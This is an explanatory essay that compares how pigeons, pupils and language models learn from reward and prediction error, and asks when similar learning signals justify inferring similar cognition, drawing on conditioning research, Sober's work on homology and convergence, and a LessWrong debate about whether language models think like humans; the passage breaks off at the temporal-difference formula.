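# When similar learning signals justify inferring similar cognition in animals and AI

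## Learning signals, cognition and the argument from one to the other

Animals, people and artificial intelligence (AI) systems can all learn from signals about how well they are doing. A laboratory pigeon gets grain if it pecks the correct one of two lit discs. A teacher tells a pupil whether an answer is right or wrong. A large language model is a neural network that engineers train first to predict text and usually train further with feedback or reward. In the first stage, the model assigns probabilities to the next word, and a training program adjusts it according to its error. Psychologists, neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers use much the same terms for all three cases, such as reward, correction and prediction error. Similar signals can tempt people to conclude that the learners also process information in similar ways.

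Inferring similar cognition from similar learning signals takes more steps than it seems to, because the word "learning" covers five different things. The *learning signal* is the quantity that tells a learner how to change, such as a reward, a correction or the error in a prediction. A *rule* turns that quantity into a change in the learner. The learner's *experience* is the series of situations in which the signals arrive. Its *starting structure* is whatever it had before the first signal, such as a brain with inborn reflexes or a network with a certain layout of connections. The *learned mechanism* is the internal process that produces the learner's behaviour afterwards.

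| | Pigeon | Pupil | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning signal | Grain after a correct peck | The word "right" or "wrong" | Error in predicting the next word |
| Rule | Pecks that bring grain become more likely | Partly the same strengthening, partly the pupil's own reasoning about the mistake | Each connection shifts slightly in the direction that reduces the error |
| Experience | Sessions with the discs | Lessons, and a life outside them | A very large body of text |
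| Starting structure | A hungry bird's nervous system | A human brain that already has language | A layered network with random connection strengths |
| Learned mechanism | Whatever now selects the disc | Whatever now produces the answer | Whatever computation the trained network carries out |

Researchers who model the brain with artificial networks already vary the factors in the first four rows separately. *Beyond the reducing valve*, a paper on modelling altered states of consciousness, lists them as objective function, learning rule, training data and architecture. An experimenter can set these four, or at least describe them. A claim about cognition concerns the bottom row, which nobody can fill in by looking at the training set-up.

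### Conditioning and the law of effect

Most of what psychologists know about learning signals comes from studying associative learning, in which links between stimuli, actions and outcomes become stronger or weaker. Associative learning has two classic forms.

In classical conditioning, one stimulus comes to produce a response because it has regularly occurred together with another. In *Conditioned Reflexes*, the physiologist Pavlov (1927) described a dog for which the sound of a metronome had become a signal for food. Saliva began to flow nine seconds after the metronome started, and the dog produced eleven drops in 45 seconds. Food placed in the mouth caused salivation within one or two seconds and required no training, so Pavlov called that reflex unconditioned and the response to the metronome conditioned. Salivating at the sight of food is also learned. A colleague of Pavlov's raised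 puppies on milk alone and then showed them bread and meat, and they did not salivate until they had eaten these foods several times.

The obvious explanation is that two stimuli become linked because they occur close together in time. An experiment that Leon Kamin published in 1969, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Associationist Theories of Thought* recounts, showed that this is not enough. Rats first learned that a light predicted a shock. Kamin then added a sound, so that light and sound together came before every shock. The rats learned nothing about the sound, although it accompanied the shock perfectly. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner explained the result in 1972 by making prediction error, the difference between what a learner expected and what occurred, the signal that drives learning. In their model the link between a cue and an outcome changes on each trial by

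ΔV = k(λ − ΣV)

where V is the strength of the link, λ is the greatest strength the outcome can support, ΣV is the combined strength of all the cues present, and k sets the speed of learning. Once the light has brought ΣV up to λ, the bracket equals zero and the sound gains nothing.

In operant conditioning, an animal learns from the consequences of its own actions, and the pigeon with its discs is a standard case. The psychologist Edward Thorndike had earlier put cats into boxes that opened when they moved a lever, and saw that the successful movement gradually replaced the useless ones. In *Animal Intelligence*, Thorndike (1911) stated this result as the law of effect. Of several responses to the same situation, those accompanied or closely followed by satisfaction become more firmly connected with that situation, and so more likely to recur, while discomfort weakens the connection. The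 greater the satisfaction or discomfort, the greater the change.

The law holds "other things being equal", and Thorndike named three of those things. The first was how often the animal had already made the response. The second was delay. If turning a button (a catch on the box) opened the door after one second, a cat would learn quickly, but if the door took 500 seconds to open, it would almost certainly never learn. The third was how readily a given response connects with a given situation, which Thorndike found hard to illustrate. John Garcia's later work with rats, also described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry, is a close parallel from classical conditioning, in which what the rats could learn from each signal depended on the structure they started with. They connected nausea with a taste but not with lights and noises, and connected a shock with lights and noises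 but not with a taste.

*After the Puzzle Boxes* (Hearst, 1999) describes how Thorndike also tested the law of effect on people. They went through long lists of words, answered each with a number or another word, and heard "right" or "wrong". "Right" made them likely to repeat an answer, but "wrong" hardly made them less likely to repeat it, and Thorndike withdrew the half of the law that dealt with discomfort. Hearst doubts that the comparison was fair, because "right" identifies the answer to keep, while "wrong" leaves open which of the others is correct, with nine left if there are ten possible numbers. The two words gave the learner very different amounts of information, even though they look like the positive and negative values of one signal.

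In another of these experiments, blindfolded people tried to draw four-inch lines hundreds of times. They improved little with practice alone, but they did improve when Thorndike told them the length of each line. Because the drawing was much the same in both conditions and the signal differed, the experiment cleanly separates signal from experience.

None of this settles what the learner acquires. Thorndike believed that satisfaction strengthens a bond between situation and response but is not itself part of what the animal learns. Hearst stresses that, on this view, a trained cat does not expect food or freedom; it simply comes to "feel like" pressing the lever. Rescorla and Wagner's model, by contrast, includes expectation in its equation. The same question arises for people. Suppose a child's father makes dinner every time he comes home. The child may acquire a bare link, so that the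 thought of the father brings on the thought of dinner, or a belief with the structure of a sentence, such as "If Daddy is home, dinner will come soon." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry uses this example to argue that associative learning need not produce an associative structure. The difference matters because the child can reason from the belief (no dinner yet, so perhaps he is not home) but not from the link.

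### How engineers train a language model

An artificial neural network consists of layers of simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical weight that increases or decreases the signal passing through it. *Superposition mechanism as a neural basis for understanding others*, a paper that uses such networks to model social understanding, describes the weights as initially random, so that the network has no specific function until it is trained. The layout of the layers is fixed before training, so a language model starts as a designed architecture with random weights.

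The first stage of training is text prediction. The model receives a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which may be a word or a piece of one. The training program compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows, usually measuring the error as −log p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. The error is about 0.7 when p is one half and 4.6 when p is one in a hundred.

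The program then has to work out which of the network's weights, often billions of them, contributed to the error. This is what backpropagation does. Starting from the error at the output, it works backwards through the layers and uses the chain rule of calculus to compute, for each weight, how much the error would rise or fall if that weight changed slightly. An optimiser then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

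new w = old w − η × ∂(error)/∂w

where η sets the size of the step. Backpropagation is thus part of the rule and should not be confused with the signal. The signal, at the output, is the gap between the probability given to each word and what occurred, counted as 1 for the word that came next and 0 for every other. Anyone who sets that gap beside λ − ΣV will see why people find the comparison with animals attractive. Both are differences between an outcome and an expectation.

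A model trained only to predict text is an awkward assistant, so engineers train it further. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, describes the common sequence. Engineers first train the model to imitate curated answers to instructions. They then train it on human preferences, which they collect by showing people two candidate answers and asking which is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second network, the reward model, learns to predict these judgements, and engineers train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization adjusts the language model from the ranked pairs without a separate reward model. Both methods penalise the model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

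A third kind of signal comes from a program that checks the answer. The program compares the solution to a math problem with the known result, or runs code against tests, and gives a reward if the answer passes. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026) extends this idea to open-ended writing by breaking a reference answer into checkable components of content and style.

Language models learn from reward, as pigeons do, only in the later stages of training. In the first stage they learn from prediction error, which specifies the correct word at every step. A reward indicates only how well the learner did, not what it should have done instead, and in that respect the later stages resemble training with grain or the teacher's "right". But by then the network has already been trained on an enormous amount of human writing, so it starts the later stages with a learned mechanism unlike anything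 a pigeon starts with.

### What would count as similar cognition

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* adopts the psychologist Sara Shettleworth's broad definition of cognition as "the mechanisms by which animals acquire, process, store and act upon information ...". The pigeon's conditioned pecking is already cognition on this definition, so it is more useful to ask which mechanisms the bird has than whether it has cognition. The definition does not refer to consciousness or feeling. Because it is worded for animals, applying it to a computer requires a further assumption, that cognition can arise in systems built very differently if their parts are suitably arranged. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025) call this the cognition thesis in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*.

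If cognition consists of mechanisms, "similar cognition" can still mean solving the same task, using the same algorithm (sequence of steps), or using the same internal representations (in arithmetic, the states that stand for the numbers). Two pupils who multiply 25 by 16 and write 400 solve the same task. They use different algorithms if one multiplies in columns and the other notices that 16 is 4 times 4 and goes from 25 to 100 to 400. A machine that multiplies in columns in binary uses the same algorithm as the first pupil, at a general level of description, but different internal representations.

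Each claim needs its own evidence. A score shows only that both systems solve the task. Telling the algorithms apart requires looking at which problems take longer and where mistakes occur. The column method, for instance, goes wrong at the carrying, and the shortcut doesn't help with 23 times 17. Comparing representations usually requires looking inside the system, and even this has limits. *Beyond the reducing valve* cites a large comparison in which networks with quite different architectures and objectives predicted the brain's visual representations about equally well, so a good match with the brain does not show which signal produced it. Sharing a representation also does not imply sharing an algorithm, since the two pupils both think in decimal digits but use different methods.

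Test scores need careful interpretation because performance, what a system does on a given test, can differ from competence, what it is able to do under suitable conditions. Voudouris and colleagues illustrate this difference with research on object permanence in dogs, the ability to keep track of an object that is out of sight. In the standard test, an experimenter puts a reward into a movable container, moves the container behind a screen, leaves the reward there and then shows the dog that the container is empty. A dog that had kept track of the reward would look behind the screen. Dogs do not do so reliably, and early researchers concluded that they lacked object permanence. Later work found that the container distracted the dogs, so they tracked it instead of the reward. Several independent measures now suggest that dogs do have object permanence.

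Voudouris and colleagues see the same mistake in tests of language models. Models have made errors in sums with very large numbers, but these errors do not by themselves show that models cannot handle quantity. A model receives a long number as chunks of digits that depend on what was common in its training text, and its results improve greatly when engineers reduce this problem. The opposite mistake is to infer a competence from a success, as observers did with Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its owner's unintended cues.

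### The argument in four premises

With these distinctions in place, the inference from signals to cognition can be written out in full.

1. Two systems learned from similar signals.
2. Similar signals tend to produce similar mechanisms.
3. The systems' other differences do not matter here.
4. No rival explanation accounts for their shared behaviour as well.

Therefore the two systems probably share the cognition in question.

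For example, someone might argue that because a pupil and a language model both learned arithmetic from correction and both now get their sums right, the model works with quantities much as the pupil does.

The first premise is the easiest to check because it concerns the training set-up, but its truth depends on how finely one describes the signals. A pigeon and a chess program both learned from reward, but perhaps only one of them learned from a delayed, all-or-nothing reward. A coarse description makes the first premise easy to satisfy but the second hard to believe.

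The argument depends mostly on its second premise, which is a generalisation. Thorndike held a very strong version of it. He argued in *Animal Intelligence* that the laws of effect and exercise (the law of exercise is that repetition strengthens a connection) account for all learning, including human reasoning. He concluded that the human mind only connects situations with responses, as other animals' minds do. The experiments with lines and word lists later led him to demote the law of exercise and drop half of the law of effect. These revisions do not refute the second premise, but they are a reason to be cautious about relying on a law that fits the behaviour only roughly.

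The third premise covers the remaining rows of the table: the rule, the experience and the starting structure. The word "here" matters because which differences are relevant depends on the capacity under discussion, and this has to be argued for each case. A pigeon's feathers don't affect whether it sorts pictures as a person does, but the way a language model receives digits has a good deal of influence on whether it adds as a person does.

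According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on comparative cognition, the philosopher Julian Reiss holds that support for a hypothesis depends on how many alternatives researchers have eliminated and how plausible those alternatives were. When a simple explanation and a sophisticated one fit the evidence equally well, comparative psychologists have often resorted to Morgan's canon, the rule against explaining animal behaviour by a higher mental process if a lower one will do.

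The conclusion says "probably", and no amount of care with the premises will turn it into a proof. Different mechanisms can produce identical behaviour on any finite set of tests, and a tendency has exceptions. Probability theory shows how the parts combine. Let S be the hypothesis that the two systems share a mechanism, R the best rival, and B the behaviour that researchers observed. Then

odds of S over R after B = odds before B × P(B given S) / P(B given R)

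The first three premises affect the odds of a shared mechanism before anyone looks at the behaviour. The fourth concerns the fraction, which compares how likely the behaviour is under a shared mechanism and under the rival explanation. As an invented example, suppose that these are the only two hypotheses, that the odds start even, and that a shared mechanism would produce the behaviour nine times in ten. If the rival would produce it eight times in ten, observing the behaviour raises the probability of a shared mechanism only from 50 to about 53 per cent. If the rival would produce it one time in ten, the probability rises to 90 per cent. An impressive performance can therefore be very weak evidence for a shared mechanism if the rival would be about as likely to produce it.

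So the argument can also fail even when its conclusion is true. Two systems that learned from different signals may still have arrived at the same algorithm, and examining their errors or internal states directly could show this. The arithmetic also does not determine how probable it must be that two systems think alike before a scientist should assert it. Raising the threshold reduces false claims of similarity but causes scientists to miss more real similarities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry, the right balance depends partly on how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

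## Common descent, similar problems and similar training as evidence

Similar learning signals make a shared mechanism more likely only if something connects the signals to the mechanism. Biologists face much the same problem when two species behave alike. The species may have inherited the similarity from a common ancestor (homology) or evolved it separately because they faced similar problems (convergence). Philosophers have worked out fairly precisely what each lets us infer about minds, and AI training can be compared with both.

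### Why a relative's mechanism is evidence

People often explain what others do by looking at their own case. In *Evolution and the Problem of Other Minds*, the philosopher Elliott Sober (2000) points out that the same form of inference is sometimes sensible and sometimes silly. People who drink because they are thirsty can reasonably assume that others drink for the same reason. But someone who walks down State Street at lunchtime because they crave spicy food would be foolish to assume that everyone else on the street has the same craving.

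The fact that people have a certain mental state when they behave in a certain way is evidence that another species has it too only if there is some reason to expect the two species' mental states to be connected. Philosophers used to object that such inferences generalise from a single case, but Sober replies that the number of cases is irrelevant. If two urns of coloured balls have independent contents, a thousand balls from one reveal nothing about the other, but if the contents are connected, even one ball can be informative. This reply rests on an argument by the statistician I. J. Good, who showed that an observation supports a hypothesis only in combination with background assumptions.

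Common ancestry can be a reason to infer that two species produce the same behaviour by the same mechanism. Suppose that either of two internal mechanisms, M and A, could produce a behaviour B. Researchers know that people use M, and they observe B in another species. If the distant ancestors of both species had neither mechanism, a single change could explain M in both, because a common ancestor could have acquired M and passed it on. If the other species uses A instead, at least two changes must have occurred.

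When biologists reconstruct family trees, they prefer the tree that requires the fewest evolutionary changes, a principle called cladistic parsimony. For example, sparrows and robins have wings, and crocodiles do not. Assuming that the common ancestor of all three was wingless, the wings require one change if sparrows and robins are each other's closest relatives, but two if robins are closer to crocodiles. The primatologist Frans de Waal applied this principle to minds, arguing that when a close relative of ours behaves as we do, the simpler hypothesis is that the same mental process lies behind the behaviour.

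But why should a hypothesis with fewer changes be more credible? Sober derives this from three assumptions: a descendant is more likely to have a trait if its ancestor had it than if its ancestor lacked it, no change is certain or impossible, and lineages evolve independently once they have separated. It follows that

P(people have M | the other species has M) > P(people have M | the other species has A)

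and the fact that people use M therefore favours the hypothesis that the other species uses M over the hypothesis that it uses A. The first assumption is weaker than it looks. Descendants may usually lose the trait, as long as they would be even less likely to have it if their ancestor had lacked it.

The same reasoning explains why de Waal put more trust in close relatives. In Sober's model, the correlation between two species is the product of the strengths of the links that join them on the tree. Suppose species X and Y each have a link of strength 0.8 to their common ancestor. Their correlation is then 0.64. If the path from X to a third species, Z, has three links with strengths of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.64, their correlation is only about 0.41. Close relatives are better evidence if traits change at the same rate throughout the tree, but they may not be if a trait changed unusually fast on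 a short branch.

Sober's argument also shows why some comparisons between species are poor. Biologists speak of "slave-making" in ants, but ants and people did not inherit this behaviour from a common ancestor. It arose separately in each, so attributing the same psychology to both is no more parsimonious than attributing different ones. Parsimony also favours neither hypothesis when the nervous systems of two species are known to produce B through different physical states. Those states could still amount to the same mental state, just as two differently built calculators can both add, but evolution had to produce both physical states in either case.

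Evidence for a simple ability also doesn't extend to a richer one. Even if chimpanzees have beliefs and desires about objects, they may not have beliefs about what others believe. Crediting them with such beliefs reduces the number of evolutionary changes we have to assume only if they do something that beliefs about objects alone could not explain.

The inequality also doesn't specify how much the probability rises, so an increase from 5 to 6 per cent would satisfy it. Sober (2018), in *Ockham's Razor and Chimpanzee Mind-Reading*, agrees with de Waal that human-like hypotheses about chimpanzees are more parsimonious in the biologists' sense, but he finds it "dubious" that this is enough to make them more probable than their rivals. He defends the more modest claim that if humans have a trait, chimpanzees are more likely to have it too.

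### When the same ability evolved twice

Wings are the standard example of convergence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on comparative cognition, a bat's wing consists of extended digits, a bird's wing evolved from a forelimb, and an insect's wing is an outgrowth of the exoskeleton. All three are rigid, because a wing must be rigid to produce lift. Convergence supports inferences only about the traits that the shared problem requires. Someone who knows only that an animal flies can infer that its wings are rigid, but not that they contain bones.

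Western scrub jays hide food in many places and come back for it later. *Episodic-like memory in a simulation of cuttlefish behavior* describes a well-known test of their memory. The jays stored a preferred food that spoils and another that keeps. After a short delay they searched mainly for the preferred food, but after a delay long enough for it to have spoiled, they went to the food that keeps. To do this, they had to remember what they had hidden, where, and how long ago. Psychologists call this ability "episodic-like" because human episodic memory also involves consciously reliving an event, and the birds' searching cannot show whether they do that.

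Cuttlefish also appear to keep track of what they have eaten, where and when. Their lineage split from that of jays over 550 million years ago, so if both animals have episodic-like memory, it may well have evolved twice. Both live where the food supply varies, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the ability could be a shared solution to that problem.

The mechanism may still differ between people and cuttlefish. In people, episodic memory declines with age, probably because the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, deteriorates. Cuttlefish have no hippocampus. *Episodic-like memory is preserved with age in cuttlefish* (Schnell, Clayton and colleagues, 2021) compared six cuttlefish that were not yet fully mature with six near the end of their lives, and found that the old ones had kept the ability. With groups this small, the study could have missed a modest decline.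 Still, the difference in how memory ages suggests that the ability depends on different mechanisms in mammals and cuttlefish, which success on the memory test alone would not suggest. It doesn't show whether those mechanisms carry out similar steps.

The chimpanzee and human lines separated only 6 to 8 million years ago, which by Sober's reasoning makes the human case good evidence about chimpanzees. Yet in *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) Fail a What-Where-When Task*, the animals did not show the combined memory being tested. They still found rewards by associating them with particular locations. One failure does not show that chimpanzees lack the competence, just as the early tests with the movable container did not show that dogs lack it. But common descent only makes similar cognition more probable, and an animal can find the food without using the kind of memory the experimenters meant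 to test.

The philosopher Paul Griffiths has a more general objection to reasoning from convergence, which requires two species to have faced the same problem. In *Evo-Devo Meets the Mind*, he argues that the problem depends partly on the animal. The usual view is that the environment sets the problem and natural selection shapes a trait to solve it. But embryos develop in partly independent units, and natural selection can adjust two abilities separately only if mutations can change one without changing the other. Otherwise, evolution has to find one solution for both.

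Suppose that in one species the memory for hidden food and the memory for rivals' territories grow from the same developing tissue, while in another they develop separately. The two species face different problems, even though an observer would say that both need to remember food, because in the first species any improvement to food memory also changes territorial memory. To show that jays and cuttlefish solved the same problem, researchers would need to know about such constraints in the distant past of both animals, and they rarely do.

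Biologists need a family tree to establish a homology, and they can often build one from other traits. *The importance of homology* explains that homologous traits share many properties across species because of common ancestry and shared development. Griffiths concludes that researchers may extend experimental results to homologous traits in other species, but that current models of evolution don't justify doing the same for convergent traits.

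This is a strong objection to inferring a mechanism from convergence, but convergence can still be useful. Alexandra Schnell and her colleagues value distantly related species because they help identify what drives the evolution of intelligence. Many cephalopods, the group that includes cuttlefish and octopuses, live short and solitary lives. If they turn out to reason about causes, a complex social life cannot be the only thing that produces this ability.

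### Which of the two training resembles

Suppose engineers train two networks separately, on similar text and with the same measure of error. Each starts with its own random weights, and neither inherits any of its learned mechanism from the other. Similar pressures act on both, so any resemblance that training produces is a case of convergence.

Griffiths's objection therefore applies to machines too. Two learners can reduce the same error and still face different problems, because difficulty depends on the learner. An addition method that suits a pupil, who sees a long number digit by digit, may be awkward for a language model that receives the number in chunks of several digits.

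Some trained systems have a common ancestor, because developers often copy a trained network and train the copies further for different jobs. The copies all start with whatever mechanism the original had, so Sober's argument applies to them with little change.

Networks that share an architecture but were trained separately fall in between, since they start with a similar structure but have no common trained ancestor. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared the internal activity of different language models using a similarity score on which 1 is a perfect match. The trained models scored 0.612, while versions with random weights scored 0.864. The shared architecture therefore accounts for a good part of the resemblance, and training made the models less alike. The remaining similarity was mainly in how the models process their input, and it was greatest on hard problems, where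 their reasoning failed. The untrained networks' high score also shows that networks can score as similar on such measures without sharing any ability.

A person and a language model share neither weights nor architecture. Sober concluded in 2000 that reasoning from one's own case is unjustified for extraterrestrials and "arguably" for computers. Engineers build a chess program to produce good moves, which gives no reason to think it finds them the way a person does. Researchers can still investigate how the program works, but the human case gives them no evidence to start from.

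But ancestry is only one of the common causes on Sober's list. Children tend to speak Korean if their parents do, though there is no gene for Korean, and students of the same teacher tend to resemble each other because each resembles the teacher. A language model trained on human writing is closer to such a student than to the chess program of 2000. What a student learns, though, depends on what the lessons contain. A student who sees only that 25 times 16 is 400 could use any method to get the answer, whereas one who sees the columns and the carrying written out will probably learn that method. Human text contains both bare answers and worked solutions, so a model trained on it may well learn some human methods and not others.

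Researchers who study language disagree about how much similarity to expect between language models and the human mind. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) discusses an objection by the linguist Philip Resnik, who compares language models to boxes made by aliens and asks why anyone would expect "mechanistic correspondences" between the boxes and the human mind. The paper accepts the comparison but predicts more convergence than Resnik does, because researchers keep finding representations in neural networks that resemble those linguists had proposed for people. These findings are relevant evidence, but a model and a person could represent a sentence in the same way and still process it differently.

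Using psychological tests on language models raises a problem even before anyone compares mechanisms. Millière and Rathkopf (2024) point out that psychologists' methods rely on many assumptions about how people typically work, and that there is no prior reason to think these hold for language models. Good's lesson applies here too. Without those assumptions, a test result that supports a hypothesis about a person may support nothing about a model.

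### A worked example

The odds formula from the previous section shows how much a shared cause contributes and how much must come from other evidence. Suppose researchers know how system A performs a task and want to know whether system B uses the same mechanism. The figures here are illustrative. Because A and B had similar training, the researchers start with a probability of 0.30 that B uses A's mechanism, or odds of 3 to 7.

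B then passes a test. It had a probability of 0.9 of passing if it uses A's mechanism and 0.6 if it does not, so the new odds are

3/7 × 0.9/0.6 = 9/14

which is a probability of 0.39. Success has moved the researchers very little, because most of the other mechanisms that B might have would also have passed.

Next they look for a signature, a pattern of errors, limits, biases or timing that some mechanisms predict and others do not. They find one in B that has a probability of 0.8 if B uses A's mechanism and only 0.1 otherwise. The odds become

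9/14 × 0.8/0.1 = 36/7

and the probability jumps to 0.84. But now suppose that B's training data included records of how A behaves. B could have picked up the signature from these records, whatever mechanism it uses, so the probability of finding it without A's mechanism is no longer 0.1 but, say, 0.6. Then the odds are only

9/14 × 0.8/0.6 = 6/7

and the probability is 0.46. (Multiplying the ratios in this way assumes that passing the test makes the signature neither more nor less likely once it is settled which mechanism B uses.)

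The starting figure of 0.30 is open to dispute, and the effect of changing it depends on whether B could have copied the signature.

| Starting probability | After success on the test | After a signature B could not have copied | After a signature B could have copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.84 | 0.46 |
| 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.75 |

If B could not have copied the signature, even people who started with very different views all come to think a shared mechanism is more likely than not. They still disagree about whether it is more likely than not when B could have copied the signature, and each can regard the result as roughly what they expected.

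Biologists rely on similar reasoning when they look for common ancestry. Sober (National Humanities Center, 2010) refers to "Darwin's Principle", which concerns the value of nonadaptive similarities as evidence of common ancestry. Sharks and dolphins both have streamlined bodies, but fast swimming favours that shape in any lineage, so the similarity is weak evidence of kinship. The remnant of a tail at the base of the human spine is better evidence of kinship with monkeys, because people have no use for a tail. An odd mistake shared by two minds can likewise be evidence of similar cognition, provided that neither could have learned it from the other.

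### Predicting people and thinking like them

Language models are an example of a system B that has been exposed to a great deal of information about A, in this case people. Developers train them on text full of people's mistakes, biases and lines of argument. This led to a 2023 dispute on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, over whether training on human text makes a model's cognition human-like.

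In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, Jacob Cannell wrote that his theory of the brain had correctly predicted that language models would mirror many human biases, quirks and limitations. He argued that training on the internet is training on human thoughts, and therefore partly distils human minds, much as engineers distil one network by training another on its outputs. Elsewhere he argued more generally that brains and language models end up with similar internal functions because they learn from much the same data with similar objectives, and both approximate the same ideal of inference.

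A critic replied that this general argument would also apply to systems that work nothing like a brain. An ideal predictor with unlimited computing power could learn from the same data with a similar objective, yet predict what people write by simulating whole universes with people in them. A commenter on *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* objected to inferring similar cognition from similar errors. Human thoughts are among the causes of internet text, so modelling them is one way to predict the text, but there are other ways, and a system that reproduces a person's mistake may have arrived at it differently.

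Yudkowsky, the writer on AI risk whom Cannell was criticising, had made a similar case a few weeks earlier. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), he argued that predicting a text can take abilities that its writer never needed. (GPT is OpenAI's series of language models.) For example, a web page might list the product of two large prime numbers, followed by the two primes. Whoever made the list only had to multiply, but predicting the primes from the product requires factoring it, which is far harder. Yudkowsky also compared a model to an actress who knows a man well enough to predict his errors and perform them on stage, without being as error-prone herself. He thought it would be surprising if models ended up thinking as humans do, because their task is different from being human, and harder.

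*LLM cognition is probably not human-like*, posted on the forum a month later, made the more general point that a system can predict a process well without resembling it in structure. A programmer can often work out in her head what a short program will print, but her brain does not translate the program into machine code and carry out the instructions one at a time, as a computer does. The post attributes the similar errors of people and models to their similar level of skill. A model and an inattentive person may both be mediocre at a task, and many different processes can produce a wrong answer.

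Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, probably gave the best reply on Cannell's side, although he was answering Yudkowsky and did not defend Cannell's conclusion. He pointed out that brains also try to predict what their senses will deliver, and that this task is just as unlimited as predicting the internet. We can therefore learn little about a real predictor from what a perfect one would have to do. Because real predictors have limited resources, Kulveit argued, random human errors are hardly worth predicting, while the most efficient way to predict systematic errors is often to run something like the process that causes them.

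This blocks the inference from "a harder task" to "an alien way of thinking". It also answers the critic's ideal predictor, since neither brains nor language models have unlimited computing power. It doesn't show that a model's cognition is human-like, and Kulveit did not claim that it did. He thought that differences in architecture and resources could lead either to thinking as a person would or to predicting people in a very unhuman way. Some computations that are easy for a brain may be hard for a network, and a network with room to memorise thousands of common mistakes may be able to predict them without reproducing their cause.

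Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, agreed with Yudkowsky that models probably think very differently from humans, but he distinguished two ways they might be useful. A model might become clever because that helps it predict what people write, or it might reach good answers by predicting what people would write. He suggested testing whether a model forecasts a news event better directly or by predicting a person's step-by-step reasoning about it. To the extent that the second method works better, the model has learned to copy useful human steps, which lead to correct conclusions for the same reasons as they do in people. The model is then like the pupil who has seen the carrying written out. This version of Cannell's view is more limited but easier to test, because it concerns the reasoning a model writes down and leaves open what happens inside the network as it produces each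 word.

How strongly an error suggests similar cognition depends on its details. One commenter on Cannell's post asked an early OpenAI model to predict the output of a short Python program that swaps the values of two variables, 3 and 5. The model correctly gave their product as 15 but said that the first divided by the second was 1.0, when the answer after the swap is 5 divided by 3, or about 1.67. The commenter thought this was the sort of mistake a person makes when not paying attention. Someone else objected that a person would be more likely to answer 0.6, the result of forgetting the swap. The objection is a good one, because 0.6 would point to a particular lapse and 1.0 does not.

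Even an answer of 0.6 would be ambiguous, though, if the training text contained programs in which people had made that mistake. Both sides could accept the observation and keep their opinions, as in the last column of the table. The commenter with the Python example later proposed a test that would avoid this problem, in reply to *LLM cognition is probably not human-like*. A process new to both people and models would generate a complex but partly predictable sequence. A person would hear the sequence as sound, an untrained network would receive it as tokens, and the experimenter would check whether both were surprised at the same points. A match would be much stronger evidence of similar cognition, because the network would have had no human responses to copy.

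Some existing measurements, such as thinking effort, are also harder to explain by copying, because text rarely records how long its author spent thinking. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) finds a match in effort and attributes it to shared computational constraints, not to equivalence between models and people. Comparisons with brain activity give a mixed result. In *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026), language models' ratings of meaning accounted for the alignment between speakers' and listeners' brains about as well as human ratings did, but the models organised the dimensions of meaning differently.

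It would be equally mistaken to conclude that a model cannot think like a person because it was trained to predict. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, argue that anyone who dismisses models as "just next-token predictors" needs to give further justification. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* points out that evolution selected human brains for survival and reproduction, but a person doing a math problem is not thinking about reproduction. The post also describes research at the AI company Anthropic on how its model Claude predicts the end of a line of text. The researchers found that Claude represents the relevant quantities as spiral curves in a six-dimensional space and compares them by rotating the curves. Nobody could have guessed this from the training signal, so the example counts equally against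 Cannell's general argument, which infers the internal functions from the data and the objective.

In Preposterous Universe's *Chandra Sripada on How LLMs and Humans Are Cognitive Cousins* (2026), the host is persuaded by Sripada's case that language models have in important respects rediscovered how people think. But the models have changed since 2023. A reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* remarked that by 2024 it no longer mattered in practice what a model would learn from human text alone, because developers now also use synthetic data and human feedback. When developers reward a model for solutions that no person wrote down, copying becomes a less likely explanation for any human-like pattern in those solutions. Cannell's main reason for expecting such a pattern also becomes weaker, because less of what the model has learned comes from human minds.

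## What pigeons and AI systems share when both learn from reward

The obvious similarity between a pigeon and a program that learns the board game Go from its own wins and losses is the learning signal, which psychologists and engineers both describe as an error in predicting reward. Copying cannot explain any similarity in how the two learn, because the pigeon has read no human text and the program has no records of pigeons to copy.

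### From one cue to a chain of cues

In Rescorla and Wagner's rule, ΔV = k(λ − ΣV), the link between a cue and an outcome grows in proportion to the remaining error, λ − ΣV, so an animal learns less from each trial as its predictions improve. Suppose a light regularly comes before food, the learning rate k is 0.3 and the greatest possible strength λ is 1. On the first trial the animal expects nothing, so the error is 1 and the link grows to 0.30. On the second trial the error is 0.70 and the link grows by 0.21 to 0.51. On the third the error is 0.49 and the link reaches 0.657.

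Kamin's rats learned nothing about a sound because a light already predicted the shock. This effect is called blocking, and the rule implies that it can be partial. Suppose the experimenter adds the sound after only three trials with the light, and the animal learns equally fast about both. The remaining error is 0.343, which the light and sound split equally over further trials, so the sound's associative strength ends at about 0.17. If the two cues had started together from zero, each would have ended at 0.5.

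Blocking is common among animals. *Simple minds* (Heyes, 2012) cites demonstrations in insects, molluscs and flatworms, and in people doing fast tasks that left them little chance to reflect. Blocking is therefore a useful sign of learning from prediction error, although people can also produce it by reasoning.

Rescorla and Wagner's rule treats each trial as a single event with one outcome, but many rewards come only after a series of steps. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from reward, handles such series with the temporal-difference error:

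r + γV(s′) − V(s)

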